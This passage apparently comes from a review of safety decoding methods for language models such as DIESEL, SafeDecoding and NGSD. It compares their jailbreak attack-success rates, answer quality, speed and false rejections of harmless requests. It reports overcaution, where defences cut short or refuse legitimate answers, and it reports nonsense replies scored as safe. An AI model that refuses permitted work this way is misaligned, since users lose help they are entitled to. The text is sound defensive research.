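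| Llama 3 | 4.64 → 4.29 | 4.91 → 4.64 | 4.56 → 4.35 | 3.90 → 3.58 | 4.12 → 3.69 |
| Mistral | 3.22 → 2.85 | 4.35 → 4.37 | 3.89 → 3.95 | 2.36 → 2.11 | 2.89 → 2.61 |
| Vicuna | 4.01 → 3.42 | 4.77 → 4.67 | 4.37 → 4.38 | 3.23 → 2.68 | 3.43 → 3.01 |

With DIESEL, the average grades fell by 0.32, 0.16 and 0.33 points. Root Defence Strategies reported grades for two models, where the averages fell by 0.11 and 0.21. The DIESEL paper calls its losses of 4.8% to 8.3% modest, but the lowest possible grade is 1, so the losses are 7% to 11% when measured from that minimum. Helpfulness and depth fell most, which would be expected if DIESEL cut some answers short or made them less specific.

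The earlier version re-ranked more heavily and reduced factual accuracy more. Llama 3's truthful answers on TruthfulQA fell from 60% to 51%, though Ganon and colleagues described the two scores as comparable. The published version re-ranks more gently, which may be why that loss disappeared.

Neither version measured the quality of replies to harmful requests, and nonsense can receive a good safety score. The GPT-4o judge had instructions to give irrelevant or nonsensical replies the best possible safety rating. One request for a hacking program produced a summary of a *Star Trek* episode, and the reply to another drifted into a law firm's list of services. In the published version, one reply contains the unfinished instruction "<generate 2 sentences here>" and another breaks off in the middle of a word. These replies are all safer than a working answer, but they are not the "soft" and nuanced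 replies that DIESEL is meant to offer in place of a refusal, and a safety rate does not distinguish between the two.

### Similarity to a topic

Because DIESEL scores closeness to a topic, it may rate a warning about drug abuse as badly as an offer to sell drugs. The list that Ganon and colleagues chose combines three sets, one of which is mostly bare topics such as "Guns", "Virus", "Sex" and "Crime". Another includes "specialized financial, medical, or legal advice", and an ordinary, harmless answer about a prescription could come close to that description.

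Tests of different lists are consistent with this. On Mistral, the bare topics cut the success rate of one jailbreak from 80% to 20%, while longer descriptions taken from the judge's categories cut it only to 36%. Those descriptions specify that the reply must enable, encourage or endorse the crime, so they should have done at least as well if the embedding model could use that distinction. In a second experiment, attack success was 55% with long descriptions and 32% when they were split into 95 short phrases.

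The score uses the closest concept, so adding concepts to the list can lower the safety score but never raise it. With the threshold fixed at 0.6, each addition makes the stop rule at least as likely to fire, on harmless replies as well as harmful ones. The combined list of 65 concepts gave the best protection, but part of that gain may be the same as raising the threshold. Ganon and colleagues write that DIESEL can take in any number of concepts without losing performance. They base this on TruthfulQA, where accuracy stayed at about 37%, but few of its questions are likely to be about guns or drugs.

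The paper reports no test of how often DIESEL stops or distorts legitimate answers to harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as those in the safe half of XSTest. In its one experiment on a harmless subject, Llama 3 wrote stories from horror titles while DIESEL steered it away from concepts like "ghost" and "haunted". Similarity scoring should be best suited to removing a topic, yet the judge found less horror in only 38% of the stories.

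Researchers had already encountered both problems when trying to reduce toxic wording. Welbl and colleagues found in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) that, after strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the automatic scorer about the texts it still rated as toxic. Xu, Pathak and colleagues found in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) that detoxified models got worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minority groups, because the classifiers had learned to associate those words and dialects with abuse. DIESEL could plausibly make a similar mistake. Its list includes "Racism" and several descriptions that name race, religion and disability, and a reply supporting a minority group may lie close to them.

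### Running time

DIESEL took 1.34 to 1.46 times as long as standard decoding on the three main models. The overhead shrinks as the base model grows, from 63% on a 1-billion-parameter Llama to 3% on the 33-billion-parameter Vicuna, because the embedding model stays at 24 million parameters.

Scoring time should also grow with the length of the reply. The embedding model reads text in both directions, so unlike the scorer in Reward-Augmented Decoding, it has to reread the whole reply for each candidate. A reply five times as long therefore needs about 25 times as much scoring. The timings are reported without reply lengths, so they don't show how fast DIESEL would be on long answers.

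RAIN searches ahead and judges possible continuations, and reports of how much this slows decoding vary widely. Ganon and colleagues measured 8.9 times the standard decoding time on Mistral, 20.0 on Llama 3 and 22.6 on Vicuna. An earlier version of their paper reported 186, 190 and 202 times for the same three model families. RAIN's developers reported about four times on their largest models. Ganon and colleagues suspect that RAIN is slower in their tests because chat models write longer replies. That might explain the gap from the developers' figure, but not the gap between the two versions of their paper, since both give this explanation. Different limits on the search or on reply length seem more likely. DIESEL is faster than RAIN by any of these measurements, but RAIN's overhead can't be summarized in a single figure without the settings used to measure it.

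### Several decoders on the same tests

*Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* compares SafeDecoding and Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD) with a new method, Neuron Guided Safe Decoding (NGSD). NGSD's developers have an interest in the ranking, but their measurements include GSM8K, which is much harder to pass with damaged text than MMLU. A GSM8K answer takes several steps of arithmetic, and one wrong digit can spoil it.

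NGSD uses a small safety-trained expert, as SSD does, but intervenes only after the expert and the base model have disagreed for a while. At each token it measures the disagreement $I_t$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities, and updates a running total:

$$m_t = \Big(1-\frac{1}{\tau}\Big)\,m_{t-1} + I_t$$

When the total $m_t$ reaches a threshold, the decoder mixes the two models' probabilities for that token using SafeDecoding's formula and resets the total. For example, with $\tau = 2$ and a threshold of 1, three disagreements of 0.6 in a row give totals of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05, so the third triggers an intervention. After a single disagreement of 0.6, the total decays without triggering one. Before writing, the base model rates how risky the request is, and this rating sets the expert's share of the mix to either 90% or 10%.

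The table gives GSM8K accuracy, then the average Just-Eval grade.

| Base model | No defence | SafeDecoding | SSD | NGSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 21.5% / 4.29 | 10.5% / 4.01 | 13.6% / 4.04 | 17.8% / 4.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.5% / 4.75 | 68.7% / 4.45 | 69.1% / 4.23 | 78.8% / 4.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% / 4.83 | 82.3% / 4.31 | 93.3% / 4.78 | 93.3% / 4.73 |

SafeDecoding lowered accuracy by 11 to 13 points on every model, which halved Vicuna's score. This is surprising because the method is meant to steer only the first few tokens and leave the rest to the base model. *Light Alignment* attributes the loss partly to correcting every token in the same way, so these runs may have applied SafeDecoding to the whole reply. Safeguards that don't steer decoding can also reduce accuracy. Adding a safety reminder to the prompt lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy to 69.1%, as much as SSD did.

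Measuring quality by word overlap can miss a loss of accuracy. Under SafeDecoding, the word overlap between Qwen3-8B's solutions and the reference solutions fell only from 90.7 to 88.2, while the share of correct answers fell by 11 points. Wang, Zhu and Cheng found almost no loss of word overlap when they tested SafeDecoding on a Llama 2 model, but accuracy may still have dropped.

Selective intervention preserved performance on arithmetic better than on harmless requests. On FalseReject, a set of harmless requests that look malicious, NGSD lowered the share handled properly from 79% to 65% on Vicuna, from 22% to 17% on Llama 3.1 and from 60% to 45% on Qwen3-8B. These figures don't match the claim in *Light Alignment* that NGSD reduces harm without more false rejections. Larger fixed shares for the expert lowered attack success quickly, but usefulness fell almost in proportion, and no single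 value did well on both.

The benefit also depends on how safe the base model already is. Vicuna dates from 2023 and had little resistance to jailbreaks, so almost any defence improved it. Qwen3-8B is newer and resisted most of the attacks without a defence. SafeDecoding raised attack success on Qwen3-8B in five of six settings. In the three settings with the most prompts, attack success rose from 2.7% to between 12% and 14%, so the undefended model was both more accurate and harder to attack than the model with SafeDecoding.
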